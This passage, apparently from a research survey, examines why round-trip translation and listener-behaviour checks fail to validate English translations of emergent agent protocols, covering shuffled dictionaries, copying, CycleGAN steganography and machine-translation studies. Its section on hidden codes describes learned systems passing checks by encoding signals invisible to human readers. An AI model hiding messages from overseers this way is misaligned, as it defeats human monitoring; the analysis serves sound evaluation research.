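In *Speaking Your Language* (2024), Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues tested only translation into the protocol. Their speaker saw five neighbouring numbers from a longer sequence, with the target hidden, and the listener saw the whole sequence and had to pick the target from several candidates. The researchers compiled a dictionary from statistical associations between messages and situations, then used it to build messages for the trained listeners, which would have been right 20% of the time by chance. Messages for special positions, such as the start of the sequence, led to the right choice 90% of the time on average but made up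 only about 1% of the vocabulary. Messages that combined a number with its position relative to the target averaged 30%, although one pair of agents reached 78%. Lipinski and colleagues suspect that some messages depend on context in ways that their randomly assembled ones ignored. A back-translator could make the same mistake, and the behaviour check would then fail even if the English was right.

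### When the listener barely uses the message

A behaviour check is informative only if a wrong message would have changed what the listener did. This is usually true in a simple referential game, because the listener can't find the target without the message. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) recommends that researchers studying more complex environments first ask whether the agents use their messages at all.

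Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found agents that sent informative messages to partners that ignored them. Two agents exchanged messages before acting in games with random payoffs, which both could see. The messages carried information about what their sender was about to do, which the paper calls "positive signaling". It uses "positive listening" for messages that influence the agent receiving them. When the researchers trained new agents but replaced every delivered message with a random one, the sent messages were just as informative, although no partner could have used them. This happened because the same network layers produced the action and the message, so the two were correlated. With separate networks, the correlation nearly disappeared.

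To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC). In each test game, the tester gives the listener every possible message in turn and records its action probabilities. If *p*(*m*) is the weight of message *m*, then

CIC = average over games of Σ *p*(*m*) *p*(*a* | *m*) ln [*p*(*a* | *m*) / *p*(*a*)]

where the sum runs over messages and actions, and *p*(*a*) is the average probability of an action over all the messages. This is the mutual information between message and action within a game. Calculating it across games instead would miss a listener that responds to "I will take action 1" differently depending on the payoffs. For longer interactions, *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, defines the measure as the reduction in uncertainty about the listener's actions when one also knows the messages.

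CIC depends on how the messages are weighted. Lowe and colleagues weight each message by the probability that the speaker would send it in that particular game. The toy speaker always sends the same message for a given scene, so this weighting would make its CIC 0 no matter how closely the listener follows the messages. Weighting each message by its overall frequency instead gives a CIC of ln 4 = 1.39 when the listener picks from all four scenes and ln 2 = 0.69 in the bin game, which uses half of the information.

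In the random-payoff games, CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of games with two actions per player, 98% with four and 99.9% with eight. Almost any returned message would therefore have passed a behaviour check. The payoffs also made the messages redundant, since a network trained to predict the other agent's action did about as well without the message as with it.

A listener may also respond to messages in a task that hardly requires them. In one experiment in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), agents on a fully visible 6 × 6 grid succeeded 89.4% of the time with their own messages and 88.6% when the researchers set every message to 0. A bad translation could have changed the outcome of at most a few rounds in a hundred, so the success rate would hardly have revealed it.

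*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) shows how much this check depends on what information the listener already has. The agents were language models that passed on their key-value cache, the internal record a model builds as it processes text. When only the sender had the facts needed to answer a question, an 8-billion-parameter receiver answered correctly 100% of the time with the proper cache and 23 to 25% of the time with one that contained irrelevant facts. On maths and science questions that the receiver could solve alone, its accuracy with a cache from a different question was within 2.8 percentage points of its accuracy with the proper one. Although the channel was the same, only the questions that required the sender's facts could have revealed a corrupted message.

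Peters (2025), in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, objects that CIC mainly detects agents that follow orders. An agent that considers a message but rejects it for a good reason looks the same as one that ignores it. The behaviour check has this weakness too, since such an agent might act the same way on the original message and on a wrong one.

### Controls

The remedy is to run the same rounds with messages that should fail. If the listener acts the same way on those too, a pass means little. The agreement rates in the toy protocol with equally common scenes would be as follows.

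| Second message | Sorting by colour | Picking from four scenes | Listener ignores messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original again | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Returned by the colour-only translator | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Random message of the protocol | 50% | 25% | 100% |

Both 100% scores for the colour-only translator look equally good until one compares them with the random message.

Removing the message, the most obvious control, can give misleading results. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks may fail on unfamiliar inputs, such as a message of zeros, even if the real messages contain nothing useful. Cheng and colleagues observed this on medical exam questions, where replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. Random numbers with the same mean and spread as the real cache reduced accuracy to zero.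 A random control should therefore be a message that the speaker really sends, not an arbitrary string.

A message from another episode meets this requirement, much like the shuffled baseline in the content check. The tester can make the replacement more comparable by choosing an episode of the same kind. *LatBridge* (2026), for example, matches the subject or type of task and the length of the message. The other episode should have a different target, or the replacement may be correct by accident.

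However, a message from another episode can mislead the listener, so using one is not the same as giving no information. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, gave two agents one fact each for science questions that required both. The receiving agent was right 72.6% of the time without a message, 80.8% with the proper message and 46.8% with one from another question. In a simpler task with invented facts, they changed the sender's fact, and the receiver switched to the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9% of cases. This kind of control is particularly convincing because researchers can predict which way the behaviour should change.

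Running both controls guards against wrongly concluding that the listener ignores messages. Zhang and Emu tested a small language model on school maths problems and found that receiving a message lowered its accuracy by only 1 point. But a message from another problem lowered it by 6.17 points, which means the right content restored 5.17 points. Comparing only against no message would have missed both effects.

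The number of rounds also matters, because a pass means concluding that behaviour did not change, and a small test can easily miss a change. Cheng and colleagues set their margin of 2.8 points in advance and ran 500 questions five times in each condition to show that the difference lay within it. Zhang and Emu used 40 to 100 problems per model and benchmark, and none of their plotted intervals for the value of a message's content was narrow enough to establish equality within 1 point. If 39 of 40 choices match in a behaviour check, the 95% confidence interval for the match rate is still about 87 to 100%.

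## Why a wrong translation can pass both checks

A forward translator can write the wrong English for every message and still score 100% on both checks, even if the listener follows every message closely. This happens when the back-translator makes the matching mistake, so that every message returns intact.

### Shuffling the dictionary

The argument uses the forward translator *F*, the back-translator *B* and a permutation *P* of the texts. *P* replaces each text with one from the same set and never uses a text twice, so its inverse *P*⁻¹ undoes it.

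1. Start with a correct pair of translators that returns every message, so that *B*(*F*(*m*)) = *m*.
2. Apply *P* to everything the forward translator writes. The text for *m* is now *P*(*F*(*m*)). Wherever *P* changes a text, the new one is the correct translation of some other message.
3. Let the new back-translator undo the permutation and then translate as before. It turns a text *t* into *B*(*P*⁻¹(*t*)).
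4. The round trip gives *B*(*P*⁻¹(*P*(*F*(*m*)))) = *B*(*F*(*m*)) = *m*. Every message returns intact, and the content check gives 100%.
5. The listener therefore receives the identical message both times and acts the same way, whatever the candidates. The behaviour check gives 100% as well.

The steps work for any *P*. The correct dictionary and all the shuffled ones get the same result on every score that depends only on the original and returned messages, including BLEU, FVE and the mutual information between the messages. Running more trials or using harder games doesn't help, because the check still compares a message with itself.

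The toy protocol has 24 one-to-one dictionaries, and all of them pass. One is correct, six translate exactly two messages correctly, eight translate one, and nine translate none. A dictionary picked at random from the 24 gets one message in four right on average, which is no better than guessing. This is one of the nine:

| Scene | Message | English text | Returned message | Listener picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
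| red circle | *ka* | "blue square" | *ka* | red circle |
| red square | *ki* | "blue circle" | *ki* | red square |
| blue circle | *mu* | "red square" | *mu* | blue circle |
| blue square | *mo* | "red circle" | *mo* | blue square |

Anyone who relied on the English would get both the colour and the shape wrong every time.

Step 3 is questionable because an invented protocol usually has no correct examples for the back-translator to learn from. A back-translator trained on correct examples would turn "blue square" into *mo*, and the error would show. But if it learns from the forward translator's output, or if both rely on the same wrong dictionary, their errors will match.

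Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, observed matching errors in trained systems. They took a competent French-to-English translator and a competent English-to-German translator and trained them further together, with the correct German as the only goal. The English in the middle has the same role as in a round trip, although the chain ends in German instead of returning to French. The German improved from 16.30 to 24.51 BLEU while the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. In 35 examples where the reference English had "child", one model wrote "punk" 15 times, yet in the examples that the paper prints, the German still has the correct word, *Kind*. Nothing in the training data connected "punk" with children, so the two systems must have developed this meaning during their joint training.

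### Relabelling, copying and hidden codes

Shuffling is one of several ways to return a message without translating it. Whether a translation *F*(*m*) is faithful depends on what a human reader understands from it, but the two checks involve only *F*, *B* and the listener. Any scheme that gives each message its own string can therefore pass, whether the strings are wrong English, not English, or English that differs only in ways people ignore.

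| | Relabelling | Copying | Hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example for *ki* | "blue circle" | "ki" | "a coloured shape", with two spaces after "a" |
| What the text contains | Normal English that fits a different message | The symbols of the original message | Readable English plus a signal in the spacing, punctuation or choice of words |
| Why the message returns | The back-translator reverses the same wrong assignment | The back-translator copies the symbols again | The back-translator decodes the signal |
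| What a reader notices | Nothing, without knowing the scenes | The text isn't English | Usually nothing, though the English may be vague |

Copying is easy to spot when the whole text consists of foreign symbols, but harder when only a few are mixed in with English words. It is also a well-measured problem in ordinary machine translation. With a hidden code, unlike relabelling, the visible English can be true. If the translator writes "a coloured shape" for all four messages and varies only the number of spaces, the description is true, but the reader can't tell which scene each message describes.

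The best-known hidden code comes from images. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes two networks, one trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and the other to turn the maps back into photographs, partly with the goal of reconstructing the originals closely. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, but the dots reappeared in the right places in the reconstructed photograph. When the researchers amplified the contrast of the maps, they found faint variation in areas that had looked empty. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the maps, too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstructed photographs about as much as any noise could. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect, which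 suggests most of the information was in the fine-grained variation and not in the visible map.

### Faithful translations that fail

Chu and colleagues also explain why the code was necessary. Many photographs correspond to the same map, since a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of each tree. A map with no hidden code therefore doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the original photograph.

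English can also lack words for the distinctions a protocol makes. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) imagine a mermaid who is fluent in English and in the language of sperm whales. Whales perceive their surroundings by sonar, and English has few words for this, so the mermaid may have to translate some exchanges as "(something about echolocation)". If a hundred equally common whale messages all had this translation, a back-translator would return the right one only once in a hundred times.

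The round-trip check can rank a nonsensical translator above an accurate one. Suppose agents distinguish ten shades of red and use a separate message for each, all equally often. A translator that writes "red" for all ten is right every time, but its exact-match rate can't exceed 10%. It also fails the behaviour check whenever the listener has to choose between shades. A translator that writes a different unrelated word for each message, such as "Monday" or "apple", would score 100%, given a matching back-translator.

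If English can express a distinction that the agents make, a translation that omits it is incomplete. A better translator would write "the third-darkest red" instead of "red", and would include the shapes that the colour-only translator left out, which English can easily describe. But agents may also make distinctions that people don't perceive or have no words for. A low score then reflects a difference between the two languages, and pressure to raise it favours translations that contain a hidden code.

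### What unpaired translation leaves undetermined

Researchers in image translation have worked out the mathematics of this ambiguity. In unpaired translation, a system learns from two separate collections, such as pictures of horses and pictures of zebras, without any matched pairs. The best-known method, CycleGAN, trains translators in both directions. Written for messages and texts, it minimises

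loss = *D*(*F*(messages), texts) + *D*(*B*(texts), messages) + λ × (E‖*B*(*F*(*m*)) − *m*‖ + E‖*F*(*B*(*t*)) − *t*‖)

where *D* measures the difference between two distributions and is 0 if they are identical, and λ is a weight. The part in brackets is called cycle consistency and amounts to a round trip from each side. The two *D* terms add a requirement that the round-trip check lacks: the translations, taken as a collection, must have the same distribution as genuine texts.

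Several translations can pass even this stricter test. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, give the example of a system that matches handbags to shoes of a similar style. If it turned every striped bag into a chequered shoe and every chequered bag into a striped shoe, translating back could still recover each original bag, and the shoes could still include both patterns.

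*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) describes all perfect solutions, meaning pairs of translators with zero loss. It uses automorphisms, which are one-to-one rearrangements φ of the messages that leave their distribution unchanged. If *F* and *B* have zero loss, so does the pair that turns *m* into *F*(φ(*m*)) and *t* into φ⁻¹(*B*(*t*)). Conversely, exactly one automorphism leads from any perfect solution to any other, so there are as many perfect solutions as automorphisms.

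The toy protocol has 24 solutions when all four scenes are equally common. If the red circle comes up in 70% of rounds and each other scene in 10%, an automorphism must leave *ka* in place but can rearrange the other three messages, so 6 solutions remain. Two equally common messages are enough to create ambiguity. If all four frequencies differ, only one solution remains, but it is correct only if English texts mention the scenes in the same proportions as the agents do. If the agents mostly see red circles and the English texts mostly describe blue squares, matching the frequencies produces a wrong dictionary.

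Under mild conditions, messages made of continuously varying numbers are always ambiguous. For a bell curve with mean μ, replacing each value *x* with 2μ − *x* leaves the distribution unchanged. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, prove that a rearrangement that preserves the distribution exists for any continuous density that is positive throughout a simply connected region (roughly, a single piece with no holes through it). For a single number, swapping opposite percentiles, such as the 10th and the 90th, always works.

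These solutions also turn up in practice. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, where the natural solution is to leave each digit unchanged. The networks tended to permute them instead, for example turning 2 into 6 and 6 into 2. In another experiment, the researchers translated between two types of brain scan and then flipped the output left to right, an error that would matter a great deal to a doctor. In the version trained without an extra term that discourages changes to the image, the flip raised the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01. But the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely an image matches its reference, fell from 23.8 to 15.4 in one direction and from 26.2 to 15.6 in the other.

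### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

Every known way to remove the ambiguity adds information that the round trip doesn't provide. In the toy protocol with equally common scenes, we can count how many dictionaries remain possible after adding each kind of information.

| What the tester knows | Dictionaries left |
|---|---|
| Every message returns intact | 24 |
| One correct pair, such as *ki* = "red square" | 6 |
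| Which messages are about red things | 4 |
| Which messages are about red things and which are about circles | 1 |
| Three correct pairs | 1 |

Shrestha and Fu require the translator to match several groups separately, so far fewer wrong translations can pass. For example, a bell curve is unchanged when reflected about its mean, but if two bell curves have different means, no single reflection leaves both unchanged. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) notes that two groups can be enough if they are sufficiently diverse. In the toy protocol, grouping by colour alone isn't enough, because the two messages within each colour are still interchangeable. To form groups for a real protocol, the tester would need records of what the speaker was looking at.

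A single correct pair can be enough under stronger assumptions, as Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues prove in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026). Their theorem concerns continuous data with a smooth, invertible correct translation. It also assumes that each input feature affects only some output features, in a pattern that makes it possible to isolate every input. The proof has three steps:

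1. Among the translations that match the distributions, choose the one with the fewest dependencies between input and output features. The only errors still possible are reordering the features and transforming each one separately.
2. Matching the distributions leaves only a finite number of these transformations.
3. Each remaining wrong solution agrees with the correct one only on a set of inputs with probability zero, so a randomly chosen correct pair almost certainly exposes it.

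The last step doesn't work for a small set of separate messages. Six of the toy dictionaries get two messages right and two wrong, and testing them on a pair they translate correctly would not reveal the errors. Even with images, Shrestha and colleagues recommend using more than one pair, though ten or fewer usually give sensible results.

Galanti and colleagues propose the extra assumption that the right mapping is the least complex one that matches the distributions. They measure complexity by the number of layers a neural network needs to compute the mapping. Their example is two parallel line segments of equal length. Infinitely many mappings take one segment to the other and preserve the even spread of points, but a network with one hidden layer of two units can represent only two of them. One keeps the points in order and the other reverses them, so the assumption does not rule out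 a mirror image. Simplicity does not help with the toy protocol, because its messages are arbitrary units and no dictionary is simpler than another.

Another option is to specify in advance how well each item in one collection fits each item in the other, then look for the best overall matching. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) does this with a transport cost that encodes the intended relation. With an invented protocol, though, the tester is still trying to discover that relation.

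### Can the statistics of English rule out the shuffles?

A defender of the check might reply that most shuffles would produce nonsense, because English words are not interchangeable. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a language model assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father".

They also show how to use such regularities to decipher a language without a dictionary. Suppose the English sentences are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small crustaceans), and the Welsh ones are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". *Bwytaodd* occurs in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Sharks" is the only English word that occurs twice in one sentence, and *siarc* is the only Welsh word that does, so they probably match. The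 only other animal that occurs with sharks is salmon, and the only other one that occurs with *siarc* is *eog*, so *eog* is salmon. *Bennog* is then herring, because salmon eat herring.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this kind of reasoning in a model where each sentence links two concepts, and the learner chooses the translator that makes the translations most plausible as English. With high probability, the share of sentences it gets wrong is at most on the order of

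log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Here *n* and *r* are the numbers of concepts in English and in the source language, *d* is the average number of links per concept, α is the agreement between the two sets of links, and *m* is the number of source sentences. As *m* grows, the square-root term shrinks to zero, but the other term doesn't change. Only denser links or closer agreement can reduce that term. The toy protocol has no such links, because its messages are isolated descriptions in which every colour goes with every shape. "Blue circle" is therefore as plausible as "red square", and the nine completely wrong dictionaries produce English as natural as the correct one does.

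The model also assumes that a concept has the same translation wherever it occurs, which excludes most shuffles from the start. Goldwasser and colleagues have a more general result that shows how much depends on restrictions of this kind. It limits the error to the order of

ln |Θ| / (α × min(*m*, |*T*|))

where |Θ| is the number of translators under consideration, |*T*| the number of source texts, and α now the share of texts that both languages exclude as nonsense. If any one-to-one dictionary is allowed, *K* messages have at least *K*! of them. The logarithm of *K*! is roughly *K*(ln *K* − 1), which grows faster than *K*, so for a large protocol the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. It is useful only if the translator is much simpler than the language, for example because it works word by word.

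Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) argue in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* that, for sufficiently complex languages, it may be possible to evaluate a translator from its English output alone, without interacting with the animals or observing what they are doing. Agents that discuss many subjects at length are more likely to have such a language than agents playing a referential game with a few dozen messages.

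The experimental evidence is mixed. Levy and colleagues gave their translator only English captions as a guide to what the agents' messages might be about. Its translations tended to name the main objects in a picture but miss the details, so English statistics evidently helped it match some messages to the right meanings. However, the captions came from the same collection of pictures the agents had used in their games, so the two languages had an unusual amount in common.

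Even between human languages, where correct translations exist, they can be hard to find. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, trained systems on unpaired text. Translation into English scored 23.8 BLEU from German but only 1.5 from Chinese, 2.0 from Kazakh and 0.6 from Gujarati. A system trained on paired Chinese and English text scored 26.2. Kim and colleagues found that repeated back-translation can't fix a model that starts out too poor. This is a serious problem when translating a protocol that resembles no human language.

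Fluent text can still contain relabelled words. Lee and colleagues give an invented example in which agents use the sentence "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. When they rewarded their French-to-English translator for fluent English, using a language model trained on Wikipedia, its score recovered from 12.38 to 21.63 BLEU but stayed below the original 27.18. Relabelled words like "punk" became less common but did not disappear. The researchers found none once they also rewarded the English for matching a picture of the scene, which is information from outside the text.

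## What machine translation learned about round-trip scores

With human languages, some people read both languages, so researchers can check the translation in the middle of a round trip and measure how well the round-trip score predicts its quality. Published correlations range from nearly −1 to nearly 1, depending on which systems the researchers compared and how they scored the texts.

In these studies, the source sentence corresponds to the message, and its translation corresponds to the English text. The round-trip score compares the back-translated sentence with the source sentence. The forward score compares the translation with a human reference translation.

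### Questionnaires in several languages

Brislin ran his experiments on the island of Guam. Ninety-four bilingual people, who represented ten languages, translated six essays or translated them back. He recognised that a poor translation can return well. Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, lists the three reasons he gave:

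- Both translators may follow the same rule for two words that aren't equivalent. Brislin's example is "amigo" and "friend". If both translators always exchange one for the other, "friend" returns intact even where the Spanish word means something different to its readers. This is a mild form of relabelling.
- The back-translator may make sense of a bad translation and write a good text from it.
- The forward translator may keep the grammar of the source language. A bilingual back-translator can cope with that, but the translation is useless for questioning people who speak only the target language.

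Brislin also described a test that compares bilingual people's answers to a questionnaire. Half of the group answer the first part in one language and the second part in the other, while the rest do the opposite. If a question draws different patterns of answers in the two languages, the researcher revises the translation. Brislin concluded that researchers can show that a translation is equivalent to the original by studying people's responses to both.

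The behaviour check also compares responses, but Brislin's test uses the translation itself, so a helpful back-translator can't hide the translation's faults. The agents in a referential game usually can't read English, so the nearest equivalent is a one-way test like the one Andreas and colleagues used, in which a reader of the English translation guesses the speaker's situation.

Coulthard, a medical translator who argues against back-translation, tried it on a health questionnaire that two experts were translating. The back-translation of a preliminary draft revealed no new problems and missed many that the experts had already discussed. This demonstration used only one questionnaire, so it doesn't give a general rate of missed errors.

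### Early online translators

Free translation websites made the round trip popular with people who could not read the output. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested whether they could use it to choose a website. He translated four texts of about 100 sentences each with five online systems, then translated each output back with the same system. Two texts came from French tourist websites and two from proceedings of the European Parliament.

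This produced 20 pairs of forward and round-trip scores. The correlation between them was −0.04 when measured with BLEU and 0.61 when measured with an F-score, which combines precision and recall. For two of the texts, the system with the best forward score came fourth or fifth on the round trip. Somers judged even the F-score result "nowhere near useful" for choosing a system. With only 20 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.23 to 0.83 for the F-score and −0.47 to 0.41 for BLEU. They should probably be wider still, because the pairs come from only four texts.

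The round-trip score was often higher than the forward score, especially when the forward translation was bad. According to Somers, this happened because systems that could not analyse a sentence translated it word by word, and doing the same on the way back recovered most of the original words. One system turned "tit for tat" into "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese, and then back into "tit for tat". It had copied "tat" unchanged and mistranslated "tit" as "melharuco", then reversed that mistranslation on the way back.

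A good translation could also produce a bad round trip. "Select this link to look at our home page" became quite acceptable Italian, but translating it back into English gave "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

In a second experiment, Somers compared three difficult texts with three easy ones (the story of Goldilocks, Canadian weather forecasts and phrases for tourists). The forward BLEU scores were higher for the easy texts, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six. The correlations between forward and round-trip scores were −0.31 for BLEU and 0.59 for the F-score. Six texts are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, and the interval for BLEU runs from about −0.90 to 0.67.

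Somers had no human ratings, and he pointed out that a sentence can gain points on both of his scores for having the right words even if it makes no sense. One returned sentence began "Everyone of which here delighted become us" but had a BLEU score of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. His experiments therefore show that one word-matching score didn't predict another, which is weaker than showing that round trips can't reveal quality.

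### Round trips against human ratings

*The Back-translation Score* (Rapp, 2009) compares round trips with human judgement. Rapp translated 100 English news sentences into German and back with the online system Babel Fish, then rated the German himself for fluency and adequacy. He compared his ratings with several automatic scores, including one that counts matching sequences of three characters.

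| Score | Correlation of forward score with ratings | Correlation of round-trip score with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.078 | 0.133 |
| Three-character sequences | 0.075 | 0.327 |

The character score on the round trip did best, and it needed no reference translation. But it predicted the ratings only weakly, since a correlation of 0.327 accounts for only about 11% of their variation. The 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.14 to 0.49, and all the ratings came from one person. BLEU was also a weak baseline, because its designers meant it for whole collections of text, not single sentences.

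Rapp warned that such a score is easy to game. A system that leaves every source word in place gets the highest score. So does any system with a one-to-one mapping between the vocabularies of the two languages, even if the mapping is wrong. He suggested a penalty for word sequences that don't occur in a large collection of genuine text. This would catch untranslated words and many random mappings, but not a shuffle of the toy protocol, whose texts are all normal English.

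Moon and colleagues had far more human ratings, collected for a 2019 translation competition. Instead of word matching, they used embeddings, which can detect paraphrases. They translated the output of 22 English-to-German systems back into English with eight systems, then correlated the average round-trip scores with the human ratings.

| Comparison of source and returned sentence | Lowest correlation among the eight back-translators | Highest |
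|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| chrF | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Embeddings of word pieces (BERTScore) | 0.79 | 0.96 |

These results are for a favourable language pair. Across eight directions out of English, the correlation between round-trip scores and human ratings averaged 0.22 when the scores were computed with BLEU, 0.67 with SBERT and 0.65 with BERTScore. Ordinary BLEU, which uses a reference translation, averaged 0.91. For English to Czech, round-trip BLEU correlated at −0.63 with the ratings of 11 systems, so the systems that people preferred tended to score lower.

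Correlations were generally highest where the systems differed widely in quality. When Moon and colleagues left out the weaker systems, the round-trip correlations tended towards zero or became negative. A round-trip score may therefore distinguish a terrible translator from a good one but be useless for choosing between two good ones.

The choice of back-translator also affected the result, and a better translation system did not always give a better test. Google's system had the highest BLEU score of the eight, but Microsoft's gave slightly higher correlations on all four measures. Moon and colleagues suspect that some back-translators repaired faulty translations, which made good and bad forward systems look more alike.

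Embeddings help most with differences that word matching handles poorly. Moon and colleagues tested the measures on pairs of sentences with nearly the same words. In one pair, the first sentence describes Southport Tower as the first new tower on the Macleod Trail in almost 20 years, and the second swaps the two names. Out of 8,000 pairs, chrF ranked this one 1,446th for similarity, while BERTScore ranked it 7,505th. If a round trip made this mistake, it would be much easier to detect with BERTScore. However, no comparison of the two English versions can detect the bad Portuguese when "tit for tat" comes back unchanged.

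### Copied words

*Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that copying caused the poor results of the early studies. Statistical translation systems, the dominant kind before neural networks, used large tables of phrases and their translations, and usually copied words missing from the tables into the output. If an English-to-German system leaves "reclassified" in the German text, its forward score falls, but the round trip still returns the word perfectly.

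To test this explanation, Zhuo and colleagues trained statistical systems that differed only in how many phrases they kept in the table. A smaller table meant more unknown words. They ran each system once with unknown words copied and once with them deleted, then correlated the forward and round-trip BLEU scores. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. Kendall's τ measures how well the two scores agree on the order of the systems. It is the share of system pairs ranked the same way minus the share ranked the opposite way.

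| Direction | *r*, words copied | *r*, words deleted | τ, words copied | τ, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| English to German | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Czech to English | −0.99 | 0.99 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| English to Czech | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| French to English | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| English to French | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.40 | 1.00 |

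The reversal in *r* is striking, but each figure is based on very few systems. The paper's main text mentions six systems and the appendix five. Five seems more likely, because a τ of −0.40 appears three times and six systems can't produce that value without ties.

The two measures also disagree for French to English with copying, where *r* is −1.00 but τ is slightly positive. This can happen if four systems have almost the same scores and the fifth is far away, because the fifth then almost entirely determines *r*. If both sets of scores put the four similar systems in the same order but put the fifth at opposite ends, six pairs agree and four disagree, so τ is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.20. A near-perfect *r* therefore doesn't imply a near-perfect ranking.

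The experiment shows that if a translator loses much of its vocabulary and copies the missing words, its translations get worse but its round-trip score improves. If it deletes the missing words instead, its translation quality and round-trip score both fall, because the translation back can't recover them.

Copying is unlikely to explain all the earlier failures. In "tit for tat", deleting the copied word would still have left the reversible mistranslation of "tit". Moon and colleagues also found the negative correlation for English to Czech with neural systems, while 12 older systems from a 2012 competition had a positive correlation of 0.26. Zhuo and colleagues measured copying in one neural system and found that about 9% of words in its German–English translations matched the source, compared with 17 to 21% for a statistical system. Most of the neural system's matches were names and other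 words that are the same in both languages.

Even a few systems that copy can spoil a comparison. Zhuo and colleagues used round trips to predict the scores of five neural systems, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the actual scores. After they added two statistical systems that copied unknown words, the correlation was −0.40. (Translating each output back with several different systems raised it to 0.92.)

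### Predicting the quality of neural systems

Zhuo and colleagues also tested neural systems on 20 languages, which make 380 translation directions. For two multilingual systems, they correlated forward and round-trip scores across all 380. The results depended on which language the round trip started from.

| Score | Trip starts in the source language | Trip starts in the target language |
|---|---|---|
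| BLEU | 0.78 and 0.83 | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| chrF | 0.63 and 0.87 | 0.96 and 0.96 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 and 0.53 | 0.88 and 0.90 |

Suppose a tester wants to evaluate translation from English into German. A round trip from German through English ends with this step, and the tester compares its output with the original German text. This is close to an ordinary evaluation against a reference translation, except that a machine produced the English input. That probably explains why round trips starting from the target language did better.

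The 380 directions also differ greatly in difficulty. A system trained on little Khmer will do badly on most translations from or into Khmer, which lowers both its forward and round-trip scores. A high correlation across languages therefore doesn't guarantee that the best of several systems for one language will have the highest round-trip score.

To predict forward scores, Zhuo and colleagues fitted the formula

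forward score ≈ *w*₁ × *R*ₛ + *w*₂ × *R*ₜ + *b*

where *R*ₛ and *R*ₜ are the round-trip scores for trips that start in the source and target languages, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are constants learned from translations with known scores. The predicted BLEU was off by an average of 1.8 points for the system that supplied the training data, and by about 4 points for two other systems.

Choosing between systems was harder. Zhuo and colleagues ranked five systems in each of ten directions on news texts. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.58 with round trips from the source language and 0.86 with round trips from the target language. On biomedical texts, round trips from the target language averaged only 0.47, and the correlation for English to Chinese was −0.04. With only five systems per direction, the correlation for any one direction is very uncertain, but the averages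 suggest that a formula fitted on one kind of text may work much worse on another.

The figures above all use automatic forward scores. Zhuo and colleagues also predicted human ratings of single sentences, using more than 60,000 sentences for each language pair. A combination of round-trip scores reached a correlation of 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.44 for English to German. Rapp's 0.327, from 100 sentences, falls between the two. A neural network trained to estimate translation quality did better, at 0.47 and 0.64. Adding the round-trip scores to its estimates raised the correlations only to 0.48 and 0.67.

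### Language models and a language with little data

By 2026, researchers were using round trips to test general-purpose language models. Skorobogat and colleagues had models translate 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and then back into English. Another language model compared each result with the original. It deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text needed a score of at least 80 to pass.

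The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 97% of the time on chains of languages with plentiful training data and 59% on chains that included languages such as Amharic and Guarani, where the next-best model passed only 32% of the time. A returned text full of errors is good evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't show where in the chain of five translations it happened.

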